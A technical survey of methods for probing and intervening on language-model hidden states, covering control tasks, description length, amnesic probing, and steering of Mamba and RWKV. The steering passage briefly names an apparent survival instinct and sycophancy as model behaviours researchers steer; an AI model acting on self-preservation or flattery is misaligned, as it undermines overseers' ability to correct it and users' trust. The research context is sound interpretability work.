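An untrained network changes the states and keeps the tags. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did the reverse, keeping the trained states and replacing the tags with arbitrary ones. To build a control task for part of speech:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word, with common tags more likely, so that the mix of tags stays about the same.
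3. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever its context, in the training, development and test sets.
4. Train a new probe on these labels, with the same design and settings as the original.
5. Compare its accuracy with the accuracy on the real tags.

```
selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on control tags
```

If each word is randomly assigned a tag and "back" gets the determiner tag, it is labelled a determiner in both "will back the bill" and "my back hurts". No grammatical pattern connects it to the other words labelled as determiners, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data. A probe with high selectivity predicts real tags well but is bad at memorising random ones.

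Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a bidirectional language model with two LSTM layers on top of word embeddings that it builds from characters. The results for its first LSTM layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
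| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe can learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that the hidden states encode grammar. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't raise selectivity. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units did, and it lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, as did the right amount of weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

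The two kinds of probe made different mistakes. The larger one often labelled names like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, while the treebank labels them as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it was combining two separate cues in the state, the plural ending and the proper name, into a distinction that the network itself may not make. The linear probe made this mistake less often but was worse at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases like "rental equipment".

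They also used selectivity to compare ELMo's layers with an untrained BiLSTM on top of ELMo's own embeddings. With a linear probe:

| States | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on a random network. But probes have much more trouble memorising arbitrary control tags from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe there has to rely more on grammar and less on word identity. This argument is plausible but indirect, because accuracy on control tags measures how easily a probe could identify the words, and a probe trained on real tags may rely on word identity more or less than that accuracy suggests.

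The assumption that only the probe can learn a control task is flawed, because the control tag depends entirely on the word and hidden states encode a lot about the word. Some of the accuracy on control tags is therefore due to the states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example of this with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe reached 74.48 percent on control tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes that do equally well on the same states, and it doesn't measure how much grammar the states encode.

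### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to search for a probe small enough to be selective, and Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the training data to separate trained from untrained networks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) use a single number to account for both probe size and the amount of training data.

They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the tags, and ask how many bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct all the tags. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is the probe's usual loss on that word with a base-2 logarithm. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one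 to him.

In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1 percent of the tags without compression. She and Bob then each train the same probe on those tags, with the same random seed, and use it to encode the tags up to 0.2 percent of the data. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on, roughly doubling the amount each time, until Bob has all the tags:

```
L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(tags in block i+1 | states in block i+1)
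```

Here t₁ is the number of words in the first block, K is the number of tags, and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code because it predicts later blocks well after training on only the first few.

The *variational code* includes the cost of the probe directly:

```
L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_t log₂ p_θ(y_t | h_t)
```

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over the probe's weights θ. Training finds a distribution β that minimizes the total number of bits sent. This total is the number of bits needed to describe β to someone who expects α, plus the average number needed to send the tags when the weights are drawn from β. Weights that needn't be precise take fewer bits to send, and training removes units whose weights take more bits to describe than they save on the tags.

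Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's control task and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The online results were:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on control tags, which are assigned to words arbitrarily, than on real ones. This makes sense because an embedding identifies the word, and each word has exactly one control tag, while some words have several real tags. But the code for the control tags was 75 percent longer, since the probe had to learn them word by word. With the variational code, the probe for control tags was also larger. On layer 1, training cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags,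 but only to 272 and 260 for control tags.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The random seed affected which of ELMo's LSTM layers had the higher accuracy, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

In a second experiment, on a larger corpus, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings and randomised the layers above. Accuracy was 95.7 percent for this network and 97.8 percent for the first layer of the trained one. The difference is much clearer in the code lengths, which were 294 and 192 kilobits. Even so, the code for the embeddings alone took 462 kilobits, so the random layers shortened it by 168 kilobits, compared with 270 for the trained layer. An untrained LSTM therefore makes part of speech considerably easier to predict, even by a measure that takes the probe's effort into account.

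Selectivity and code length rank ELMo's two LSTM layers differently. The second layer has higher selectivity because words are harder to identify from it, while the first has a shorter code because a probe can learn tags from it more easily by any means, including by identifying the word. Code length more directly measures how easily a word's part of speech can be extracted from a hidden state.

The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe about ten times on increasingly large samples. Its result still depends on the type of probe, so comparisons should use the same type. The method remains in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes.

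### Information and ease of extraction

All these controls assume that a probe can be too powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is a mistake if the aim is to measure how much information a state contains. They define that amount as the mutual information between the tag T and the state R:

```
I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − (cross-entropy of the probe)
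```

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag before seeing the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's cross-entropy, its average loss on held-out words, can't be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the state carries about the tag. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however large the probe is.

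Their next argument undermines the exercise. A network computes its hidden states from the sentence, so the states can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same states, one could in principle recover the sentence from the states, so they contain exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, a Transformer, but the result depends only on the states being unique. They ignore rounding, which limits how many different states a computer can store. For a left-to-right LSTM, the comparison is with the words up to that point rather than the whole sentence.

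The same argument applies to an untrained network. Training an LSTM adds no information to its hidden states, so a perfect probe would score the same on an untrained LSTM's states as on a trained one's. Its score would measure how predictable tags are from sentences, which is a property of the language.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT's states with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in eleven languages, and chose the best of 50 probes for each estimate. In English, the uncertainty about a tag was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and to 0.23 bits given BERT's state, so context reduced it by only a further 0.16 bits. In Basque, the probe did slightly worse with BERT than with fastText, although BERT's states contain everything needed to identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this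 to the limited training data.

They also object to control tasks. A control task gives each word a single tag, so "love" becomes a noun or a verb but never both, and the ideal solution is a lookup table. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. They suggest a control that replaces the state with a context-free vector for the word, as in the fastText comparison, instead of randomising the tags. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replies that the two controls are equivalent for choosing a probe.

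Pimentel and colleagues' argument is correct about information, but researchers who probe networks mostly want to know how easily that information can be extracted. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. A language model's output layer is a single matrix followed by a softmax, so it matters whether part of speech is available in a form that such a layer can use. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is sensible to study and recommend that future work define it properly. Description length is one such definition. The savings it measures can't exceed the mutual information on average, and they shrink when the tags are hard to learn from the states.

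A claim about what a state encodes should therefore include the type of probe and the amount of training data. An accuracy of 95 percent in predicting part of speech is a much stronger result from a linear probe trained on 400 sentences than from a large probe trained on a million words.

### Do good language models have to encode part of speech?

Nikoulina and colleagues tested what they call the *rediscovery hypothesis*, the idea that a network can't predict words well without representing grammar. They repeatedly removed some of a network's weights, retrained the rest, and probed the result. One of their networks was CoVe, the two-layer BiLSTM encoder of an English-to-German translation model.

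They argue that the usual worries about probes matter less here because they used the same probe on vectors of the same size, so a difference in accuracy should come from the vectors. That is fair unless the networks also differ in how easily a probe can recognise words, as Hewitt and Liang found with ELMo's layers.

For most networks and probing tasks, probe scores fell as the network's performance on its training task got worse. But CoVe's part-of-speech score hardly fell, probably because CoVe's vectors include a fixed word embedding that the researchers left intact and that predicts most tags by itself. Among the best CoVe networks, they found no significant relationship between translation loss and probe score for any task. These experiments broadly support the hypothesis, but a better probe score doesn't reliably mean a better network.

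Nikoulina and colleagues also prove that removing all information about a sentence's tags from a word's vector must raise the language model's loss by an amount that grows with ρ, the entropy of the tags divided by the entropy of the words. The proof requires ρ to be greater than 1 − σ, where σ is the information that one word's vector gives about that word, as a share of the entropy of the entire sentence. In a 20-word sentence, σ could hardly be much above 0.1, so ρ would have to be above about 0.9. The values of ρ they measured are between 0.17 and 0.43, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary sentences.

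The results still fit the prediction. Removing named-entity labels (ρ = 0.18) from BERT's last layer raised the model's loss by 0.13, and removing detailed part-of-speech tags (ρ = 0.42) raised it by 0.87.

### When a probe misses information

A probe can also fail when the information is there. It may have too little data, as in the Basque example, or too strong a penalty on its weights. The network may also store the information in a form the probe can't read.

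In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols, from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. The hidden state at the end of the input therefore has to hold the whole sequence. The larger networks, with 512 or 1,024 units, gave each position its own set of directions in that state, which a linear probe can read. The smallest, with 48 or 64 units, used the same direction for a symbol at every position and encoded the position in the magnitude along that direction.

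A simplified version makes the trick easier to see. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the vectors of the first three symbols. The network stores

```
h = x₁ + 0.4 x₂ + 0.16 x₃
```

The first symbol contributes the most, so the output layer can identify it. The network then subtracts x₁, which leaves x₂ as the largest part, and repeats this for each later symbol. This works for a long sequence because 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ... never exceeds 0.67, so the later symbols together can't outweigh the first. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

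The 64-unit GRUs repeated 97 percent of sequences correctly. A linear probe reading the whole sequence at once from the final state scored 1 percent, and a probe with a hidden layer scored 4 percent. A probe designed to subtract one symbol at a time scored 97 percent. A researcher who chose the more accurate of the two standard probes, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend, would still have concluded that the state contained almost no information about the sequence.

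The network was small, and its artificial task suits the trick because the symbols come out in a fixed order. Linear probes did well on the larger GRUs, and Csordás and colleagues only suspect that LSTMs could use the trick. The trick is unlikely to affect a probe for the current word's part of speech in an LSTM with hundreds of units, where linear probes already succeed. It could more plausibly explain a probe's failure to find the tags of earlier words, especially in a small network.

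A probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is missing. If the network performs well on a task that requires the information, the network must encode it somewhere. If there is no such task, it helps to try a second type of probe and to check that the first can recover something the state certainly contains, such as a symbol the network later outputs correctly.

The following table lists the explanations that each check can rule out.

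| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Accuracy well above the majority tag | The probe is only guessing the commonest tag |
| Accuracy above the most frequent tag per word | Recognising the word is enough to explain the score |
| Accuracy above the same probe on the word embedding | The information was already in the network's input vectors |
| Accuracy above the same probe on an untrained network | The architecture and the probe produce the score without any training of the network |
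| High accuracy with little probe data | The probe needed a large sample to memorise combinations of words |
| Low accuracy on control tags | The probe is powerful enough to memorise an arbitrary tag for each word |
| Shorter code than for control tags or an untrained network | The score took as much data, or as large a probe, as it would without grammatical structure in the states |
| A second type of probe also fails | The first probe's form alone explains its low score |

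## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

Even a probe that passes all these checks doesn't show that the network uses part of speech. Testing this requires changing either the task the network trains on or its hidden states.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the task. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a network choose the answer. They trained some BiLSTMs on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of all the pairs, then probed both groups for the tense of the main verb.

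With sentence vectors made by averaging the hidden states, the probe scored 82.8 percent on the past-tense group and 82.9 percent on the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It should have done worse on the past-tense group if networks encoded only what they need. The same design with singular subjects gave 78.8 and 79.5 percent. The rules for sorting sentences by tense agreed with an existing set of labels only 89 percent of the time, so they probably let in some other tenses, but that is unlikely to explain such similar scores.

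Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Even then, networks whose task did not require tense encoded it about as well as the others. This may be partly because an LSTM mixes its input into its states even without training, as Zhang and Bowman showed with random networks.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which an LSTM had to tell whether two strings start with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. A state with hundreds of units can hold information that the task doesn't require.

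To test whether a particular language model uses a property, researchers have to change its states.

### Correcting the states with a probe

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested whether a language model uses the information a probe finds in it. The model, by Gulordava and colleagues, has two LSTM layers of 650 units each. They studied grammatical number because English verbs agree with their subjects, which provides a clear test of whether the model uses number information. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model should give "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest". The task is harder when a noun with the opposite number, called an attractor, comes between the subject and the verb.

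They first ran the model on 1,000 sentences and labelled every state with whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural. They trained ten probes, one each for the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates in each of the two layers. In the second layer, the probe on the hidden state was 90 percent accurate for sentences where the model preferred the right verb, but only 62 percent for those where the model preferred the wrong one. The probe on the cell state was 91 and 65 percent accurate. Probes on the gates did slightly worse, and probes on the first layer did much worse.

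Next, they trained a separate probe on the cell state at each position from subject to verb and tested it at all the others. The sentences had an attractor three words after the subject. When the model got the verb right, probes trained at positions between the subject and the verb worked at the other positions in between, but the probe trained at the subject transferred poorly. The model therefore represents number differently at the subject than at the positions that follow, so a single probe trained at the subject could have missed the information a few words later.

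When the model got the verb wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the attractor. After the attractor, they did worse than chance. This suggested that the subject was the place to intervene.

Giulianelli and colleagues then stopped the model after the subject and gave the states to the probes. They compared each probe's prediction with the correct number and moved the hidden and cell states in both layers slightly in the direction that reduces the probe's error E:

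```
h' = h − η ∂E/∂h
c' = c − η ∂E/∂c
```

The step size η is 0.5. For a logistic probe with weight vector w, the correction adds η(y − p)w to the state, where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and p is the probe's probability of plural. This moves the state along the direction the probe uses for its prediction, and moves it further when the probe's error is larger. The model then processes the rest of the sentence as usual.

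In the example above, the model initially scored "suggest" at −5.70 and "suggests" at −5.75, slightly favoring the wrong verb. After the correction, the scores were −6.44 and −5.69. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense versions of them. The natural set has only 41 sentences, so its gain is just three. The nonsense set is better evidence because it is larger, with a gain of 18 out of 369 sentences.

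The correction also made probes more accurate at later words, including probes on the gates, which the researchers hadn't edited. The network's predictions of the other words hardly changed.

An improvement is more convincing than a drop in accuracy would be, since almost any damage can cause a drop. But the correction used the right answer for every sentence, so it tests what the model responds to and is not a practical way to improve it. Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, tried to make the method practical by correcting the states at every word, using signals such as the model's uncertainty. This produced only minor gains over a standard LSTM.

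### Removing single units

A probe's direction usually involves many units. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested whether individual units matter in the same language model. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured agreement on template-based sentences such as "the boy near the car greets the guy".

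Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to about chance when the two nouns differed in number. Both are in the second layer:

| Subject and intervening noun | Full model (%) | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, plural ("the boy near the cars") | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| Plural, singular ("the boys near the car") | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |

Unit 776 therefore stores number for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Their gates behave consistently with these roles. In unit 988, the input gate opens at a singular subject and then mostly stays closed until the verb, while the forget gate preserves the stored value.

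Removing either unit made little difference in short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", so the model must also encode number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on all the other units, and it could predict the subject's number for several words, but at the second noun its predictions switched to that noun's number. They identified ten units that track the most recent noun's number in this way. Removing them reduced accuracy on the easier sentences by significantly more than removing random sets of ten.

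The same property can thus have two representations with different uses, and a probe trained on the whole state may use either. The choice of test sentences also matters. On a large set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but removing unit 988 lowered it by less than ten points. The researchers could have overlooked unit 988 without the templates.

Lakretz and colleagues also found how the network controls these units. They trained a linear model to predict how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure, then selected the units to which it gave unusually large weights. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the main verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb. Its exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units push the forget gates open and the input gates closed. Removing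 all the selected units lowered accuracy on most of the sentences with an intervening noun.

Part of speech is a less promising target for this method. Carvalho found that information about it is spread over many units, so removing one unit may change nothing even if the network uses that information.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed part of speech from the whole state. Their main results are for BERT, not a recurrent network, but the procedure works on any vector:

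1. Train a linear classifier to predict the tags from the states.
2. Remove from every state the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited states and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest tag.
4. Pass the edited states to the network's output layer and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Start again from the original states, remove the same number of random directions, and compare.

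To remove a direction w of length 1, one subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

```
h' = h − (h · w) w
```

If the hidden state h is (3, 4) and the probe's weight vector w is (1, 0), removing the component of h along w leaves (0, 4). No linear classifier can then use the first coordinate, but the second is unchanged. Repeating this step with newly trained probes is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

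BERT predicted 94.1 percent of words correctly when it could see them in the input. Removing the directions that encoded 12 broad part-of-speech classes lowered this to 61.9 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 89.7 percent. When BERT had to guess hidden words from context, which is closer to what a recurrent language model does, removing the part-of-speech directions lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 54.6 percent.

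The effect differed greatly between word classes. For hidden words, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 16.6 percent on determiners and from 78.0 to 4.3 percent on conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent on nouns. Knowing that a word is a determiner leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun still leaves thousands. Without part-of-speech information, BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate".

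Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe on BERT's final states predicted whether a word starts a phrase with 85.1 percent accuracy, while always guessing the most common answer would score 59.3 percent. Yet removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but its output layer didn't depend on them. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties they tested, although six is a small number for such a test.

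### Side effects of removing information

INLP can require removing hundreds of directions. Elazar and colleagues removed 585 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states to eliminate information about a finer set of 45 tags. Removing the same number of random directions was enough to reduce word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 56.5 percent.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared INLP with two gentler methods. Mean projection takes the average state for each tag, subtracts the average for all the other tags, and removes the resulting direction. This needs one direction per tag. LEACE also uses the labels to find a small set of directions, with a mathematical guarantee that no linear information about the tags remains. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy,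 in percent, after removing the 45 tags:

| Method | Directions removed | Tag directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| INLP, repeated | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

In the repeat, removing random directions did more damage than removing the tags, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE gave clear evidence that it does, because removing random directions with these methods had almost no effect. Their results also suggest that removing the tags causes a loss of 23 to 29 points, far less than the 82 in the original experiment. Mean projection is the simplest of these methods to run on an LSTM, although a few extreme states can distort its averages.

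Removing random directions controls for how much the edit removes, but not for whether it also removes information related to the tags. Tags correlate with word identity and position, so an edit aimed at tags may remove some information about those too. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back as extra input and retrained the layers after the edit. If the loss came from missing tags, accuracy should recover, and for the 12 broad classes it recovered to 97.3 percent. This test is helpful but lenient, since the retrained layers can also learn to compensate for other damage.

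A more direct check is to probe the edited states for other properties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes to score, from 0 to 1, how completely an edit changes its target property and how well it preserves another. The target was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property was the number of a noun between the subject and verb. In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preserving the other noun's number. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers to switch singular to plural instead of deleting number, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

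Canby and colleagues suggest that switching works better because it produces states that correspond to possible sentences. "Boy" can become "boys", but English has no noun form without number. INLP's low completeness score may partly reflect this problem, since the probes that measured it were not trained on such states either. For part of speech, a comparable edit would change the hidden state for "back" from verb to noun and check whether the model starts predicting words that follow nouns.

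An edit can also remove too little. Elazar and colleagues' method targets only linear information, but a network might also use nonlinear information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) says in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. In Houghton and colleagues' Transformers, for example, noun and verb uses remained easy to separate after the shared direction was removed. If an edit doesn't change the output, a new probe should be trained on the edited states. The unchanged output is evidence that the network doesn't use the information only if the new probe fails to find it.

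### Steering Mamba and RWKV

Researchers working on newer recurrent models often add a direction instead of removing one. Paulo and colleagues tested this on Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, and RWKV version 5, with 7 billion. They used pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one with an answer that shows a behaviour, such as an apparent instinct for survival, and one with the opposite answer. The difference between the average activations for the two answers gives a steering vector:

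```
v = mean(activation | behaviour) − mean(activation | no behaviour)
edited activation = activation + m v
```

The multiplier m sets the strength and sign of the edit and usually lies between −3 and 3. The vector it multiplies is close to the one that mean projection removes, so the two methods make opposite changes along nearly the same direction.

Steering the activations that pass between Mamba's layers changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 for a similar Transformer. It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. These figures are for the layer with the largest effect, so the effect at a typical layer would be smaller.

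Paulo and colleagues also computed steering vectors for the recurrent state, the models' memory of the text so far, and found that adding them changed the models' behaviour. Steering both the activations and the state had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the two effects added together. This may be because steering the activations already alters the state. A single edit to the state can also have a lasting effect. When the researchers added a "use French" vector to RWKV's state just before its reply, the model wrote a whole story about a dog in French.

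Steering shows that a model responds to a direction, but the model may not rely on that direction in ordinary text. A large enough change could also alter the output just by disturbing the state. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) amplified different parts of one layer of a small Mamba model and compared the effects. Accuracy on an instruction-following test was 72.5 percent both without steering and when they amplified their chosen part. It fell to 67.0 percent with random parts, 46.5 percent with low-variance ones and 33.5 percent with high-variance ones.

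Multiplying a value by a fixed factor changes it more if it is large, and activations that vary a lot tend to take large values. The edits to high-variance activations may therefore have been larger than the others, so the results don't establish that these activations matter most to the model. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) controls for edit size in its Mamba experiments by comparing edits at each place with three random directions of the same length.

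Replacing an entire state avoids the need to choose a direction. *Refit the Probe* describes a test in which a small Mamba model processes two inputs with different correct answers, and researchers copy one layer's output at one position from the first run to the second. Copying the second-to-last layer's output recovered 97.5 percent of the difference in the correct answer's score on a task about odd and even counts, and 98.4 percent on a task about matching brackets, so that output was almost sufficient for the answer. But replacing a whole state may transfer several properties at once, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out for a type of Transformer. Copying the state after "back" from one sentence to another would change the word's encoded part of speech along with everything the state encodes about the preceding words.

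### Applying these tests to an LSTM

The simplest way to test whether an LSTM language model uses part of speech to predict the next word is to edit only the copy of h_t that goes to the output layer, which leaves the recurrence intact. The experiment should use the same tags that the probe predicts from h_t. These may be the current word's or the next word's, and the choice can change the effect of the edit.

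Feeding the edited h_t back into the network also tests for later effects, but the cell state still holds its own copy of much of the information, so the tag may reappear in h_{t+1}. Giulianelli and colleagues edited both the hidden state and the cell state for grammatical number, and the same is advisable here. A new probe at the following words can then show whether the tag has come back. Elazar and colleagues saw this happen between BERT's layers. After they removed the broad classes from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

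In a classifier with attention, editing the part-of-speech information in the hidden states can affect the output by changing the attention weights or the vectors they multiply. To separate these effects, one can run the classifier on the edited states twice, once with the original weights and once with weights recomputed from the edited states. If the answer changes only with the recomputed weights, the classifier was using part of speech to decide how much weight to give each word.

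## Computing the variance and entropy of hidden states

A simpler way to look for a link between hidden states and attention is to reduce each state to a single number, such as its variance or entropy, and compare that number with the word's attention weight. However, "the variance of the hidden layer" can refer to at least three quantities. Computing entropy requires first turning the state into a probability distribution, and different ways of doing this can give opposite answers.

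### Variance across units, time and occurrences

For a network with d units reading a text of T words, the three variances are:

```
across units         v_t = (1/d) Σ_i (h_{t,i} − m_t)²     m_t = average of the units in state h_t
across time          u_i = (1/T) Σ_t (h_{t,i} − m_i)²     m_i = average of unit i over the text
across occurrences   V_w = (1/n) Σ_k ‖h^(k) − μ_w‖²       μ_w = average of the n states for word w
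```

The variance across units measures how spread out the values in one state are. It gives one number per word, so it can be compared directly with attention weights. For a state with four units, h = (0.8, −0.2, 0.1, −0.7), the average is 0 and the squares add up to 1.18, so the variance is 0.295. Some software divides by d − 1 instead of d, which gives 0.393 here but makes almost no difference with hundreds of units.

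Some networks include a step that removes this variance. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) normalize the units' summed inputs at each word, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, before applying a function such as tanh. *iRNN* (2021), which describes recurrent networks that compute only with integers, defines the same operation for a vector of hidden units. If a network normalizes the hidden state itself in this way, v_t is 1 for every word and can't correlate with anything. A learned scale for each unit brings some variation back, but checking for normalization before computing v_t is still worthwhile.

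The variance across time shows which units change as the network reads. A unit with low variance can still be important. Lakretz and colleagues' number units, for example, stay nearly constant from the subject to the verb. This variance gives one number per unit, so it has no counterpart among the attention weights, which are assigned to words.

But it can be broken down by word, using the squared distance between each state and the text's average state. The average of these distances over the text equals the sum of all the u_i. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applies this idea to word embeddings, on the theory that training makes words that indicate the answer stand out. Its "variance" map highlights sentiment words well, but the paper limits the method to embeddings learned from scratch for the task. For hidden states, the distance measures how much a word's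 state differs from the others in the same text.

The variance across occurrences measures how much context changes a word's state. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, studied it in Transformers using a standard identity:

```
average of ‖h‖² = ‖μ_w‖² + V_w
```

In a middle layer of BERT, the hidden states of "once" and "winked" have similar average squared lengths, 494.1 and 485.6. For "winked", 404.5 of this comes from the average state and 81.1 from variation between contexts. For "once", the split is 239.9 and 254.2, so its state depends much more on the sentence. The total varied little across the vocabulary, so words with a longer average state had a smaller variance. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira think layer normalization contributes to this. A standard LSTM has no layer normalization, so the trade-off may not appear there.

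The identity also lets us compute V_w in one pass by keeping running averages of each word's states and of their squared lengths. But a word that occurs once has a V_w of zero, and the formula underestimates the variance of any word with few occurrences. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira fitted their trend only to words with at least ten occurrences.

### Norm and conicity

The norm of a state is its length. Conicity describes how similar the directions of a text's states are, where h̄ is their average:

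```
norm        ‖h_t‖ = √(Σ_i h_{t,i}²)        ‖h_t‖² = d (v_t + m_t²)
alignment   a_t = cosine(h_t, h̄)
conicity    (1/T) Σ_t a_t
```

The norm of the four-unit state is 1.09. The equation on the right shows how closely norm and variance are related. If the units of every state average about zero, as they do in this example, ranking words by norm gives the same order as ranking them by variance. The rankings differ only when all the units in a state shift up or down together, which changes the norm but not the variance.

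Conicity gives one number per text, and alignment gives one per word. Neither changes if all the states double in size, but conicity depends on the length of the text, because each state is part of the average it is compared with. For T states pointing in unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space, conicity is about 1/√T, which is 0.32 for ten words and 0.10 for a hundred. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* reports that random vectors have a conicity of 0.25 for single sentences from film reviews and 0.02 for a set of long hospital records. Interpreting an LSTM's conicity therefore requires a random baseline for texts of the same length.

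### Turning a state into a probability distribution

The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p_i ln p_i, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It applies to numbers that are not negative and sum to 1. A hidden state has negative values and can have any sum, so someone has to choose a conversion:

```
softmax over units   p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j)
absolute values      p_i = |h_i| / Σ_j |h_j|
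histogram            p_b = share of the d units with a value in bin b
Gaussian fit         entropy = ½ ln(2πe v_t)
clustering           p_k = share of all states in cluster k
```

The softmax turns the example state into the probabilities 0.48, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.11, which have an entropy of 1.24 nats. The maximum for four units is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The unit at −0.7 gets the smallest probability, lower than the unit at 0.1, although a strongly negative unit can matter as much to the network as a strongly positive one.

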